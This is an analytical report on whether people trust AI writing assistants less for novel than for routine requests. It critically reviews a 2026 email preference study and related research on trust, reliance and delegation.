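# Does trust in AI depend on how predictable the task is? Evidence on routine and novel requests

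## What trust, reliance and task predictability mean

Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and the engineering of automated systems study trust in artificial intelligence, including when people accept a machine's help and whether they accept it in the right cases. Writing assistants, which draft, complete or revise text for a person to send or publish, have brought those questions into ordinary office work. A common claim, which this report calls the trust gradient, is that people trust AI less as requests move from routine to novel. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) suggest a version of this claim for email, in which users adjust their trust to "task predictability".

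Two emails from their study show why the claim sounds right. In one, a manager asks a project manager for the end-of-quarter health report on every active workstream, using the team's usual quarterly template. In the other, a vice president wants to know by tomorrow morning how yesterday's regulatory announcement affects the launch plan and what options there are. Someone who gives the report to an AI knows roughly what it should look like, with the same headings and new numbers, and can compare it with last quarter's version. The regulatory analysis has no earlier version, and the project manager may not know which parts of the plan the announcement affects, so a fluent draft that misses one could look as good as a complete one.

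That intuition is reasonable but hard to test as it stands, because researchers use "trust" for several different measurements and the two emails differ in much more than predictability.

### Attitude, preference, reliance, benefit

The most cited definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, ship navigation, process plants and similar systems. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, using or following what the system produces. Lee and See place both in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automatic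 controller but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that people report trusting AI systems, and that how people treat these systems is a separate question from whether anyone can really trust a machine. Some philosophers argue that nobody can, because trust involves expecting good will and a machine has none. They may be right about the concept of trust.

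Two other measurements are often called trust. One is a stated preference for help, such as a person's answer when a researcher asks which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. This preference can reflect trust, but it can just as well reflect boredom with the task. The other is benefit, which is how much the help changes the speed or quality of the work. Benefit can be small even when trust and reliance are high, and it can also be small because reliance is too low. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that people working with an automated aid are often less accurate than the aid alone because they reject correct recommendations.

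In the published correlations that Patton collected, people's trust ratings were only weakly related to their actual use of, or agreement with, automation. The weighted average was r = .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour. The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. The extremes come from very small samples (six people for .71), and the correlations from samples of a hundred or more are all below .5. These correlations compare one person with another, whereas the trust gradient concerns the same person facing different requests, where the link between trust and behaviour could be stronger. Patton also found that trust and use tended to rise together when the automation became more reliable.

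The mismatch between trust and reliance runs in both directions. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally on the advice of either. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which the result similarly depended on what was measured. Some participants received structured information about the risks of using large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) for health questions, while others received only a generic disclaimer. The risk information lowered general trust by a little under half a standard deviation, but did not make people more confident about when to rely on the models. It shifted their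 preference between a chatbot and a web search for medical questions, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that try to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately.

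Suppose an assistant drafts ten replies, and two of them contain a false statement. Anna sends the eight correct drafts and rewrites the two false ones. Ben sends both false drafts and six correct ones, and rewrites the other two. Both rely on the assistant 80 percent of the time, which matches its accuracy, but Anna makes the right call on all ten drafts and Ben on only six. They would look the same in a study that only counted how often people accept AI text. So if such a study found that people accept more drafts for routine requests, we still wouldn't know whether they were judging the drafts well or not checking them.

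The definition best fits tasks like those in the studies it comes from, where a person accepts or rejects a recommendation that later turns out to be true or false. Drafts are seldom simply right or wrong, and people edit them. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 80 papers, that scoring human performance only makes sense where a correct answer exists. The quarterly report mostly has a correct answer, but nobody may know for months which draft of the regulatory analysis was better. Appropriate reliance is therefore hardest to measure on the most novel tasks.

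### What usually comes along with a routine request

Task predictability is how well someone can tell in advance what a good output will look like. A routine request is of a kind that the person answering it has handled before, often with a template or an earlier example available. A novel request is one for which that person has no close precedent. Routine requests are usually predictable, but a complaints officer who answers letters every day may still be unable to tell what a good reply to the next one will look like. A novel request can also be highly predictable, as when a new employee fills in the quarterly template for the first time.

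Routine requests tend to differ from novel ones in at least six other ways, any of which might affect whether people want or accept AI help. Each difference has exceptions. Among the cases below, the quarterly report, the power fluctuation and the company blog come from the scenarios of Lai and colleagues.

| Feature | Usual pattern | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional effort: the work of gathering, structuring and writing a reply | Routine requests take less | The quarterly report is routine and still requires figures from every workstream |
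| Stakes | Routine requests carry less risk | Payment details go to a supplier every month, and one wrong digit sends the money to a stranger |
| Complexity: how many parts have to fit together | Routine requests are simpler | During a power fluctuation, a facilities administrator needs a quick yes or no on whether to alert engineering |
| Outcome uncertainty: how unpredictable the result of a decision is, however familiar the decision | Routine requests have surer outcomes | A shop orders stock every week on the same form without knowing what will sell |
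| Need for a personal touch | Routine requests need less of it | A head of department writes to every retiring colleague, and each expects a letter from someone who knew them |
| Checking cost: the time and skill needed to tell whether an AI draft is right | Routine drafts are easier to check | A colleague wants a short success story for a new company blog, and the writer knows the project well enough to check it in a minute |

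Novel requests tend to take more effort, which is a reason to want help with them, but they also tend to be harder to check, which is a reason to refuse it. A template makes work both less effortful and easier to check, so a preference for AI on templated work has at least two explanations besides trust. One participant in the email study justified a choice with the words "format already existing so human validation will be faster". That reason is about checking, and it would apply equally to a novel request whose answer the writer could verify at a glance.

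Trust by definition involves having something to lose, and Lai and colleagues (2021) warn that a low-stakes task may be a poor setting for studying it. If the routine requests in an experiment are also harmless, people may delegate them without trusting the AI very much. Lee and See similarly observe that trust matters less in organisations with stable, procedure-based settings and more where nobody can anticipate what will come up. People's readiness to delegate routine work could therefore mean that such work requires little trust.

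### A predictable task and a predictable system

A system can also be predictable, meaning that its user can tell in advance what it will do, including how it will fail. An assistant might get a standard monthly headcount figure right in March and make one up in April, which makes it unpredictable even though the task is predictable. A system can also be predictable on an unpredictable task, for example if it reliably warns that it has no information about yesterday's announcement.

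Most of the older evidence concerns how predictable the system is, rather than the task. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error, which operators could work around. People even relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. These findings do not show that people trust a machine more on familiar tasks, but they would help explain such a pattern if users find an assistant's behaviour easier to anticipate on those tasks.

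The same caution applies to a well-known account of how trust grows. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, surveyed established couples and distinguished three components of trust. Predictability concerns how consistent a partner's specific behaviours have been so far. Dependability concerns the qualities of character that justify confidence when there is a risk of hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will continue to care in a future nobody can foresee. They proposed that trust develops in that order as a relationship matures. Bonnie Muir, an engineering psychologist, applied the sequence to machines and also started with the partner's behaviour. As Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise her account, the operator first forms a mental model good enough to understand and predict the system.

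There is little evidence for this order. Looking back after forty years in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the 1985 study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary, and says there is still little research on how trust develops. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested the account on operators of a simulated process plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and the order of the components was reversed, with faith mattering early and predictability late. Lee and See attribute the reversal to the operators having read what the automation was for before they saw it run. On this view, trust has no fixed stages and depends on the information people have.

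The trust gradient should depend a good deal on whether predictability or faith comes first. One of the faith items on the couples' questionnaire is about feeling secure with the partner in "unknown new situations", and trusting an assistant with a novel request calls for something similar. If predictability comes first, new users should trust an assistant with familiar work and extend that trust to novel work later, so the gradient flattens with experience. If faith comes first, perhaps because advertising has persuaded people that the assistant can write anything, new users should start with a flat gradient that steepens as they find out where the tool fails. These predictions are an inference from the two accounts, since neither the couples nor the plant operators were choosing between routine and novel requests.

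### Trust minus self-confidence

In experiments with operators of a simulated plant in the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray considered both trust and self-confidence, a person's belief that they can do the task well without the machine. Operators leaned towards manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust low, and towards the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. In its simplest form, the idea is that people rely on a machine when their trust in it, T, exceeds their self-confidence, S, and that reliance becomes more likely as T − S grows. In later experiments, Patton also found that this difference was related to automation use.

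A routine request plausibly raises T, but it also raises S, since the project manager has written the quarterly report many times and has never analysed this regulation. This is therefore not clear support for the gradient, because the change in reliance depends on whether T or S falls further as requests become less familiar.

For example, the project manager's trust in the AI and self-confidence could each be scored from 0 to 100. If trust is 80 and self-confidence is 90 for the routine quarterly report, trust minus self-confidence is −10. For the novel regulatory analysis, trust might drop to 50. If self-confidence drops to 40, the difference is +10, so the project manager uses the AI for the regulatory analysis but writes the quarterly report alone. Trust has fallen by 30 points, as the gradient predicts, but reliance has risen. If self-confidence drops only to 70, the difference is −20,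 and reliance falls along with trust. Lee and Moray's idea allows both outcomes but doesn't predict which is more common.

Subtracting self-confidence from trust also oversimplifies reliance. It gives equal weight to a point of each, and it leaves out workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system, which Lee and See include among the influences on reliance. Both quantities also depend on what happens during use. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where self-confidence was high, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. A project manager working on the tenth quarterly report is in much the same position as the drivers in the familiar city, able to notice the assistant's mistakes and to manage without it.

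## The 2026 email study behind the claim

The project manager and the quarterly report come from an experiment by Lai and colleagues on when an email program should offer a draft before anyone asks for one. Designers often assume that people want help most when they are short of time. The experiment compared urgency with three other possible influences: the effort a reply takes, the importance of the sender, and whether the request is routine or novel. The researchers brought up trust only when interpreting the results.

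The design still tests the trust gradient better than data from everyday email would, because Lai and colleagues varied novelty and effort separately. A count of the emails people hand to an AI would mix the two.

### Sixteen emails, two at a time

Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each played a project manager who had spent three years in the job at a large technology company and was running several projects at once. The emails they read varied in four ways: urgent or not urgent, high or low effort, from an important or less critical sender, and making a routine or novel request. There was one email for each of the 16 combinations. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them all, with instructions to convey the features through context without naming them, and the researchers checked that each email matched its combination.

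Participants saw two emails side by side, picked the one for which they would prefer an AI draft, and typed a reason. Each participant did this 15 times, for a total of 750 choices. The 16 emails make 120 possible pairs, so each pair came up about six times. This is a vignette study, in which people judge short descriptions of situations whose features vary systematically.

Some of the emails ask for very little. For example, an administrative coordinator wants the standard monthly headcount figure for a seating plan, any time this week. By contrast, the chief legal officer wants a plan by the end of next month for working new compliance rules into every product, which the organisation has never done before. The eight urgent emails matter most for the argument about trust.

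| Effort and sender | Urgent and routine | Urgent and novel |
|---|---|---|
| High effort, important sender | The manager wants the end-of-quarter health report on the usual template | A vice president wants to know how a regulatory announcement affects the launch plan |
| High effort, less critical sender | A fellow project manager wants a summary of dependencies among shared resources | A facilities coordinator wants a contingency plan after an outage of collaboration tools |
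| Low effort, important sender | The director wants the latest timeline slide with new completion percentages | A senior product lead asks whether the team can fit in an unplanned customer session tomorrow |
| Low effort, less critical sender | An analyst wants yesterday's slide deck sent again | A facilities administrator wants a yes or no on alerting engineering during a power fluctuation |

The study used only one email per combination, which is weak evidence about novelty in general. If participants avoided the regulatory analysis because it sounded legally risky, that would show up in the results as a dislike of novelty. Using several emails per combination could have averaged out such quirks. Two of the eight routine emails are also not obviously routine. Both come from fellow project managers who want an overview of shared resources, and neither gives any sign that someone has made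 such a request before.

Participants also had to imagine the familiarity, since none of them had ever filled in the template that the project manager's team uses every quarter. Someone who has actually written the report nine times knows which figures tend to go wrong and what the manager will complain about. Participants couldn't learn this from reading that a template exists, so the experiment may understate the effect of real familiarity, whatever its direction.

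### From choices to scores

To rank the emails, Lai and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into scores that goes back to work on chess in the 1920s. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set it out, every item has a positive score, and the scores a and b of two items A and B determine how often people choose one over the other:

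P(A over B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose three emails have scores of 6, 3 and 1. People would then choose the first over the second 6/(6 + 3) = 67 percent of the time, the second over the third 75 percent of the time, and the first over the third 86 percent of the time. The researcher starts with people's choices and finds the scores that fit them best. An email's score depends on which other emails it beat as well as on how many, so the method can rank emails that few people compared directly.

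Scores of 60, 30 and 10 would give the same percentages, because only the ratios matter. The scores therefore show which emails people would hand over first, but not whether they would hold back on the emails at the bottom of the ranking, as the trust gradient implies. A participant who is happy to let an AI draft all 16 emails and one who would prefer to write them all personally could make identical choices, because both have to pick one email from each pair.

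The model also assumes that a single ordering fits the data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling 50 people's choices can also hide disagreement between them. If half strongly preferred help with routine emails and half strongly preferred help with novel ones, the two kinds would get similar scores, as if nobody cared about the difference. Fang and colleagues describe versions of the model that allow for groups with different preferences, but these are hard to fit, and 15 choices per person is little data.

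### Effort counted for more than novelty

Lai and colleagues then used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rank orders, to measure how closely the ranking of the 16 emails followed each of the four features. Effort had the strongest correlation (ρ = 0.597) and the only statistically significant one. Routine emails tended to rank somewhat above novel ones, and emails from important senders somewhat above the others, with the same correlation for both features (ρ = 0.244). The correlation for urgency was about zero.

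If the 16 emails are ranked from least to most wanted, ρ = 0.244 means that the eight routine emails rank on average 2.25 places higher than the eight novel ones. The largest possible gap is 8 places, which would require every routine email to rank above every novel one. For effort, the gap is 5.5 places.

A gap of 2.25 places is weak evidence for a preference. Randomly assigning the labels "routine" and "novel" to the 16 emails would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. But the test was also unlikely to detect a subtle preference. Although the experiment collected 750 choices, this analysis has only 16 data points, one per email, and a gap would have needed to be nearly five places to be significant. The result is therefore compatible with no preference for routine requests or with a fairly substantial one.

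The effort result is firmer, but one of its figures is easy to misread. Lai and colleagues report that high-effort emails had 13.68 times higher odds of selection. This probably describes an email's odds of standing higher in the overall ranking, because individual choices followed effort much more loosely. If the figure applied to single choices, people would have picked the high-effort email about 93 percent of the time whenever the two emails differed in effort. Effort differs in a little over half of all possible pairs, so a rule that picked the higher-effort email, and guessed when effort was equal, would have predicted about 73 percent of choices. None of the researchers' models or rules predicted more than 61.3 percent.

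Effort could still hide or even reverse a trust gradient in ordinary use. If the two gaps simply add up, a novel email that takes a lot of effort would rank 5.5 − 2.25 = 3.25 places above a routine email that takes little. People would then hand over the novel request first, even though its novelty counted slightly against it. For example, the chief legal officer's compliance plan is novel and takes a lot of effort, while the monthly headcount figure is routine and takes little.

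Participants leaned towards AI help for emails from important senders, mainly when the request was routine. Routine emails from these senders had an average score of 0.599, and high-effort emails from them had the highest reported average, 0.626. If people delegated only work they considered harmless, they should have been less inclined to use AI for important senders. However, a sender's rank is only a rough measure of the stakes, and mistakes in a role-play have no real consequences.

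### Urgent routine emails and urgent novel ones

In their results, Lai and colleagues mention trust when making a narrower comparison, between urgent routine emails and urgent novel ones. The routine emails had an average score of 0.477 and the novel ones 0.241, a difference they describe as "perhaps reflecting greater trust in AI for predictable responses". If two single emails had these scores on the scale of the formula, people would choose the routine one about 66 percent of the time. But each figure is an average over four emails, so one popular or unpopular email could change it considerably. None of the interactions between features was statistically significant.

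The table of urgent emails suggests another explanation. Both columns contain two high-effort and two low-effort emails, and two from each kind of sender, so those features can't account for the difference. But the four routine emails can be answered with information that already exists, such as metrics or a file, while the four novel ones require the project manager to judge or decide something, such as whether the team can meet a customer tomorrow or whether engineering needs a warning. Since the hard part of answering the customer request is deciding whether to say yes, a participant could trust an AI to write a good reply and still see no use for it.

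Several of the emails also require almost no drafting. People don't need a writing assistant to answer yes or no, or to attach yesterday's slides. Among the low-effort emails that are not urgent, the routine ones ask for a confirmation and a headcount figure, while the novel ones require real writing: a paragraph on project architecture and a short success story. The difference between routine and novel emails is therefore partly a difference in how much text each reply needs, even among emails labeled as equal in effort.

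Lai and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the interactions are real. They base this on a random forest, a prediction model that averages many decision trees. In that model, combinations of features accounted for 61.7 percent of what the researchers call feature importance. But across four types of model, adding these combinations did not improve average accuracy, which was 59.5 percent with them and 59.7 percent without. The researchers explain that the combinations mostly repeat what the single features already contain.

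The way they built the combinations creates another problem. For each pair of emails, they multiplied the difference in urgency by the difference in type (routine or novel). One pair might contain an urgent and a non-urgent email that are both routine, and another an urgent and a non-urgent email that are both novel. The difference in type is zero in both pairs, so the product is also zero in both, and the model cannot distinguish them. But testing whether urgency works differently for routine requests requires comparing those two pairs. The importance scores therefore add little to the case for a special preference for urgent routine emails.

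The preference for routine emails was weaker among people who often use AI (ρ = 0.217, or 2 places) than among those who use it infrequently (ρ = 0.298, or 2.75 places), which is what one would expect if trust begins with predictability. However, the difference is only three quarters of a place, the groups were small, and frequent users may have been more adventurous to begin with. Other groupings also did not all show the same pattern, since people who handle more than 100 emails a day had a stronger preference for routine requests than those who handle a moderate number.

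### Where trust enters the argument

The claim that people adjust their trust to task predictability comes from the study's analysis of 750 written justifications. About 10.1 percent mentioned a template or an earlier example, and 14.3 percent expressed a belief that AI could do the task well. As evidence for the claim, Lai and colleagues report that mentions of a template or example frequently appeared with this belief. Another 1.3 percent, or roughly ten justifications, mentioned that a draft would be easy to verify.

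Few of the justifications can have more than one theme. The 750 justifications received 769 theme codes in total, so if each has at least one code, at most 19 have more than one. Even if all 19 combined a template with a belief in AI's ability, they would make up 2.5 percent of the justifications and about a quarter of those that mention a template. The actual number must be lower, because Lai and colleagues also describe urgency and complexity as frequently occurring together. More overlap would be possible if some justifications had no code, but the researchers list all 750 as coded.

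The theme for AI capability covers beliefs that AI can perform well "due to clear requirements or structured tasks", so a participant who wrote that the AI could follow last quarter's format would fit both that theme and the one for templates. Overlap between the two themes would therefore come partly from how the researchers defined them, and it would be poor evidence that people adjust their trust to how predictable a task is.

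A language model coded the justifications. It proposed themes from a sample of 150, consolidated them into a codebook, and applied the codebook to the full set in batches of 50. The researchers reviewed the output at every phase but report no measure of how often an independent human coder would have agreed with it. This may not matter much for a broad theme such as urgency, but it matters more when the argument depends on a couple of dozen justifications at most.

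Some participants had something like trust in mind. One wrote that "AI seems like it would be able to accurately write this", which is close to trust in Lee and See's sense. Another chose AI because the task "uses the same report I've used before, and can save me time", which is about effort. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that templates can matter for both reasons. Familiarity also gave people reasons to refuse help. In 12.8 percent of justifications, participants said the task was too simple for AI to be worth using, a larger share than mentioned a template.

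The researchers never asked participants how much they trusted an AI with either email. The exit survey included questions about how often participants used AI for email, how comfortable they were with it, whether they preferred writing with it because it saves time, and whether they worried about what coworkers would think. Adding a trust rating for each email would have been simple, and it would have let the researchers check whether ratings fell from routine to novel requests and whether choices followed the ratings.

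### What people said and what they chose

The claim about trust is also in tension with the study's main recommendation, which is to learn from what people do instead of asking them. The study's title says that users mispredict their own preferences, yet the claim depends on participants' own explanations. Urgency was the most common theme in the written reasons, at 20.3 percent, but it had no measurable effect on the ranking. If the researchers are right to discount what people wrote about urgency, they have little reason to take what people wrote about templates at face value.

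The evidence for the mismatch comes from comparing what participants said mattered to them (stated preferences) with what their choices implied (revealed preferences). At the end of the session, participants ranked the four features by importance. Urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, and routine versus novel came last. Effort, the strongest influence on their choices, came a close second at 2.18, although Lai and colleagues call the mismatch a "complete preference inversion".

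To see how much the mismatch would affect an email program's accuracy, the researchers compared simple rules for predicting the 750 choices. A rule based on the stated ranking, with weights of 40 percent for urgency, 30 for effort, 20 for sender and 10 for routine versus novel, predicted 57.7 percent of choices correctly. A behavioural rule that gave urgency no weight, effort 55 percent, and sender and routine versus novel 22.5 percent each predicted 61.3 percent. Equal weights predicted 58.9 percent. The gap between the stated and behavioural rules is statistically significant but amounts to 27 choices out of 750.

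The comparison also favours the behavioural rule, because its weights were calculated from the same 750 choices it was then used to predict. The weights are the correlations 0.597, 0.244 and 0.244, rescaled to add up to 100 percent. The best machine-learning model is a fairer benchmark, because the researchers tested it on choices left out of its training. It reached 60.5 percent, still significantly better than the stated rule. The stated rule also exaggerated the difference between urgency and effort, giving them weights of 40 and 30 although people ranked them nearly equally.

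Poor self-knowledge is one possible reason for such a gap. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, list others, including a mismatch between what the researcher measures and what people have in mind, and preferences that vary with the context. Both may apply to the emails. The exit survey asked people to rank the features by how important they were to an email being "worth drafting", without mentioning AI. An urgent email may well be worth drafting, whoever drafts it. Urgency could also be a reason to get help with a long report due tonight, but a reason to answer a yes-or-no question oneself. These effects would cancel out in the overall ranking, even though a participant who listed urgency would be telling the truth.

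The same goes for the contrast between the reasons people gave during the task and afterwards. Urgency appeared in 20.3 percent of the justifications but in 66 percent of the final reflections, which Lai and colleagues interpret as massive over-reporting. But the first figure is a share of choices, while the second is a share of people. Someone who mentioned urgency in three of 15 justifications, or 20 percent, could accurately list it at the end as something they had considered. The survey form also showed "factor1, factor2, factor3" as a model answer, which may be why the average reflection contained 2.8 themes.

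Other experiments find that people's reports about themselves are incomplete but useful. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, with real money at stake. An AI predicted 74 percent of their later choices when it saw their earlier ones, and 71 percent when it saw only the instructions. Much of the difference arose because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Ellis and Huang note that the email study offered no monetary incentive and collected stated preferences only in a limited form.

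Chen and colleagues analysed 1,396 people's ratings of chatbot answers and found that concrete remarks were more informative about how people rated than general priorities were. People who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in their ratings. General statements that they valued qualities such as factuality or creativity did not predict which measurable features of the text they would reward. This suggests measuring trust by asking people whether they would send a particular draft after a quick look, and relying less on general questions about AI and "routine tasks".

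People can also underestimate how much they rely on AI. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products, and asked for their opinion of each product before and after each source. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it influenced their judgement more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, similarly report that people underestimate how often they use AI and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks. If that carries over to email, surveys may be especially misleading about routine work.

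Asking people about trust is still useful, and it is the usual way to measure an attitude. But people seem to report their attitudes better than they report how far those attitudes explain their behaviour. A participant may be right that they trust AI more with the quarterly report but wrong that this is why they chose it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and on students thinking aloud, describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they had little trust in it. They trusted human experts more but avoided asking them for fear of embarrassment. Someone who saw only which source the students used would have been wrong about which they trusted more.

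### Described emails and real drafts

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that two levels per feature cannot capture degrees of urgency or novelty, and that the scenarios leave out factors such as emotional tone and political sensitivity. The participants were knowledge workers, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for customer service staff who work largely from templates, executives whose assistants manage their correspondence, or people who write in other languages. They also note that they measured preferences only once, so they cannot say how these change as people gain experience.

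A more basic limit for the trust gradient is that no participant received a draft. "Behavioural" in this study means choosing between two descriptions, so participants had no chance to find an error, spend ten minutes correcting a draft or regret sending one. Within that setting, the experiment gives good evidence that people prefer AI help with emails that take more work to answer. Participants also leaned towards AI help with routine rather than novel requests, as expected, but chance could easily have produced that result. The idea about trust is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on these emails.

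Other researchers have measured something closer to actual use. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote emails and could click a button to generate a draft. Of 228 participants, 175 clicked it in both of the tasks that offered it, and the researchers also measured how much of the AI's text people kept. Japanese participants were far more likely than Americans to use the button in both tasks (96.6 versus 64.0 percent). Americans who never clicked it mostly wanted to express themselves in their own words or doubted the quality of AI writing. One of them mentioned trust, saying, "I don't trust AI in cases that touch on very intricate matters." But intricate matters can be familiar, so this remark is not clearly about novelty.

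## What writers and workers say they would hand over

The email study collected short typed reasons for choices between invented messages. Interviews and larger surveys ask about a wider range of tasks, many from respondents' own work. Several of the reasons respondents give for handing over routine tasks have little to do with trust.

### Routine emails and the writer's voice

In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers about which parts of their writing they would let an AI do. They recruited through social media and email and looked for a range of genres, so the group included novelists, academics, a poet, a screenwriter and someone who writes internal project documentation. Participants had to have used AI writing tools before, and 11 had written professionally.

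Time pressure, the importance of the text, confidence in their own abilities, and trust in the AI all affected how much these writers would hand over. Routine emails came up under importance. A short-story writer would give AI very little responsibility for an important project, but said of an email they were just sending off, "I would give it almost all the work, honestly." A newspaper writer happily lets Gmail finish emails, but notices "an irony in pressing Tab to write 'Yours sincerely'". A hobbyist fantasy writer leaves grammar and spelling to AI because "I don't associate that with the voice."

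These writers may well trust an AI to produce a passable email, but they said they would hand it over because it doesn't matter much to them. As assistants improve, writers who hold back out of distrust should hand over more, but those who hold back because the text is personal may not. If a routine email becomes important, say because the recipient has just lost a parent, the writer may want to write it themselves even though the assistant is as reliable as before.

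Some of the writers did talk about distrust. An essayist said, "I don't particularly like the writing style. I don't trust it enough." This complaint about style would apply to routine text too, since the essayist expected to find something to correct in any paragraph. A fiction writer did not trust AI to judge whether readers would understand a text, because the writer's audiences were so varied. This comes closer to suggesting that trust depends on predictability, since it is harder to predict what will work for an unfamiliar audience.

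Self-confidence mattered too. The fantasy writer gets help describing settings, which they feel they are not very good at, but writes the characters' dialogue and thoughts alone. Neither kind of writing is obviously more routine than the other.

The interviews also show that a piece of writing can be both routine and novel. A novelist who also writes research papers feels little ownership of the papers because their format is so rigid, even though the research is new, and is "fine to delegate the vast majority of that process to someone else". In fiction, the same person cares most about the sentences and regards many of the ideas as already in circulation. Reza and colleagues describe this as a difference between owning the content and owning the form. An academic might therefore let an AI phrase a completely new argument, while a novelist might refuse help with even the most conventional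 scene.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these reasons is. The writers were all under 35 and already used AI. The researchers were studying ownership, so their questions invited people to talk about it.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured ownership directly in *Who Owns the Text?*. Each of 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. On a 7-point scale, their sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, although both took less mental effort to write. The type of text could account for part of this drop, since everyone wrote the email without AI and the other two with it.

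A second comparison in the experiment avoids this problem. Half the participants received suggestions based on a sample of their earlier writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, and the share of AI text in their drafts was about five percentage points higher. So a better match with the writer's voice may increase reliance even if the writer's trust in the system's accuracy stays the same. This may not be true for every writer. The screenwriter in the interviews said they would feel "a little violated" by an AI that learned to copy their style.

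### Forty-five tasks from everyday life

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults about tasks that an AI agent, a program that can plan and act on its own, might do for them. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life. The researchers recruited through their own networks and then through an online survey platform, and accepted only people who had used AI before. More than half of the participants used language models at least daily.

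People rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the task completely, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). They also rated how much they would trust different helpers with the task, from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a person and an AI working together.

The results for three areas are especially relevant to writing.

| Area | Tasks | Average willingness (0 to 4) |
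|---|---|---|
| Communication | Drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments, dealing with customer service | 2.37 |
| Workplace | Processing reimbursements, applying for jobs, reviewing job applicants, monitoring computer security, drafting HR messages | 1.96 |
| Creative work | Designing games, visual design, making videos, writing stories or articles, research for creative projects | 1.93 |

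Only travel ranked above communication, at 2.40, and mental health came last, at 1.51. People wanted an AI to do the entire task in 25.3 percent of answers about communication and 11.1 percent of answers about the workplace.

The workplace tasks scored about as low as the creative ones, even though they include processing reimbursements, which is very routine. This complicates the conclusion that people will delegate routine messages but not creative work. The workplace average also covers reviewing job applicants, so it is a poor guide to how people rated either task. Tasks that involve writing appear in all three areas. About 58 people rated each task, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few for comparing individual tasks, and they did not measure how routine the tasks were. The survey therefore cannot show whether routine tasks rank higher once stakes and privacy are taken into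 account.

Wheeler and colleagues estimated how each rating related to willingness to delegate, holding the other ratings constant. Privacy concern made practically no difference. Neither did the two ratings of stakes, which covered how much a task affects a person's long-term well-being or identity and how much it affects people they care about. Consistent with the privacy result, people were on average more concerned about privacy for workplace tasks (3.09 out of 5) than for creative ones (2.46), yet were almost equally willing to delegate both.

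If people trust an AI less when a mistake would be serious, stakes could still affect what they would hand over, but an analysis that holds trust constant would not show this. The questions about stakes also measured how much a task matters rather than how much harm a mistake would do. Planning a workout, for example, may matter a great deal to someone's health even if no single mistake would be dangerous.

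Trust in the AI had the strongest relationship with willingness. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more willingness, while each additional point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with 0.08 points less. Across areas, trust ranged from 3.33 for learning to 2.49 for mental health. If the same relationship holds between areas as within them, this difference would account for about 0.4 points, or roughly half, of the gap in willingness between learning and mental health.

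The survey also asked whether people had done each task before, which is close to the distinction between routine and novel requests, but the analysis does not separate this from experience with AI. People who had used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points. The comparison group included both people who had done the task without AI and people who had never done it, so familiarity with the task might explain part of the difference.

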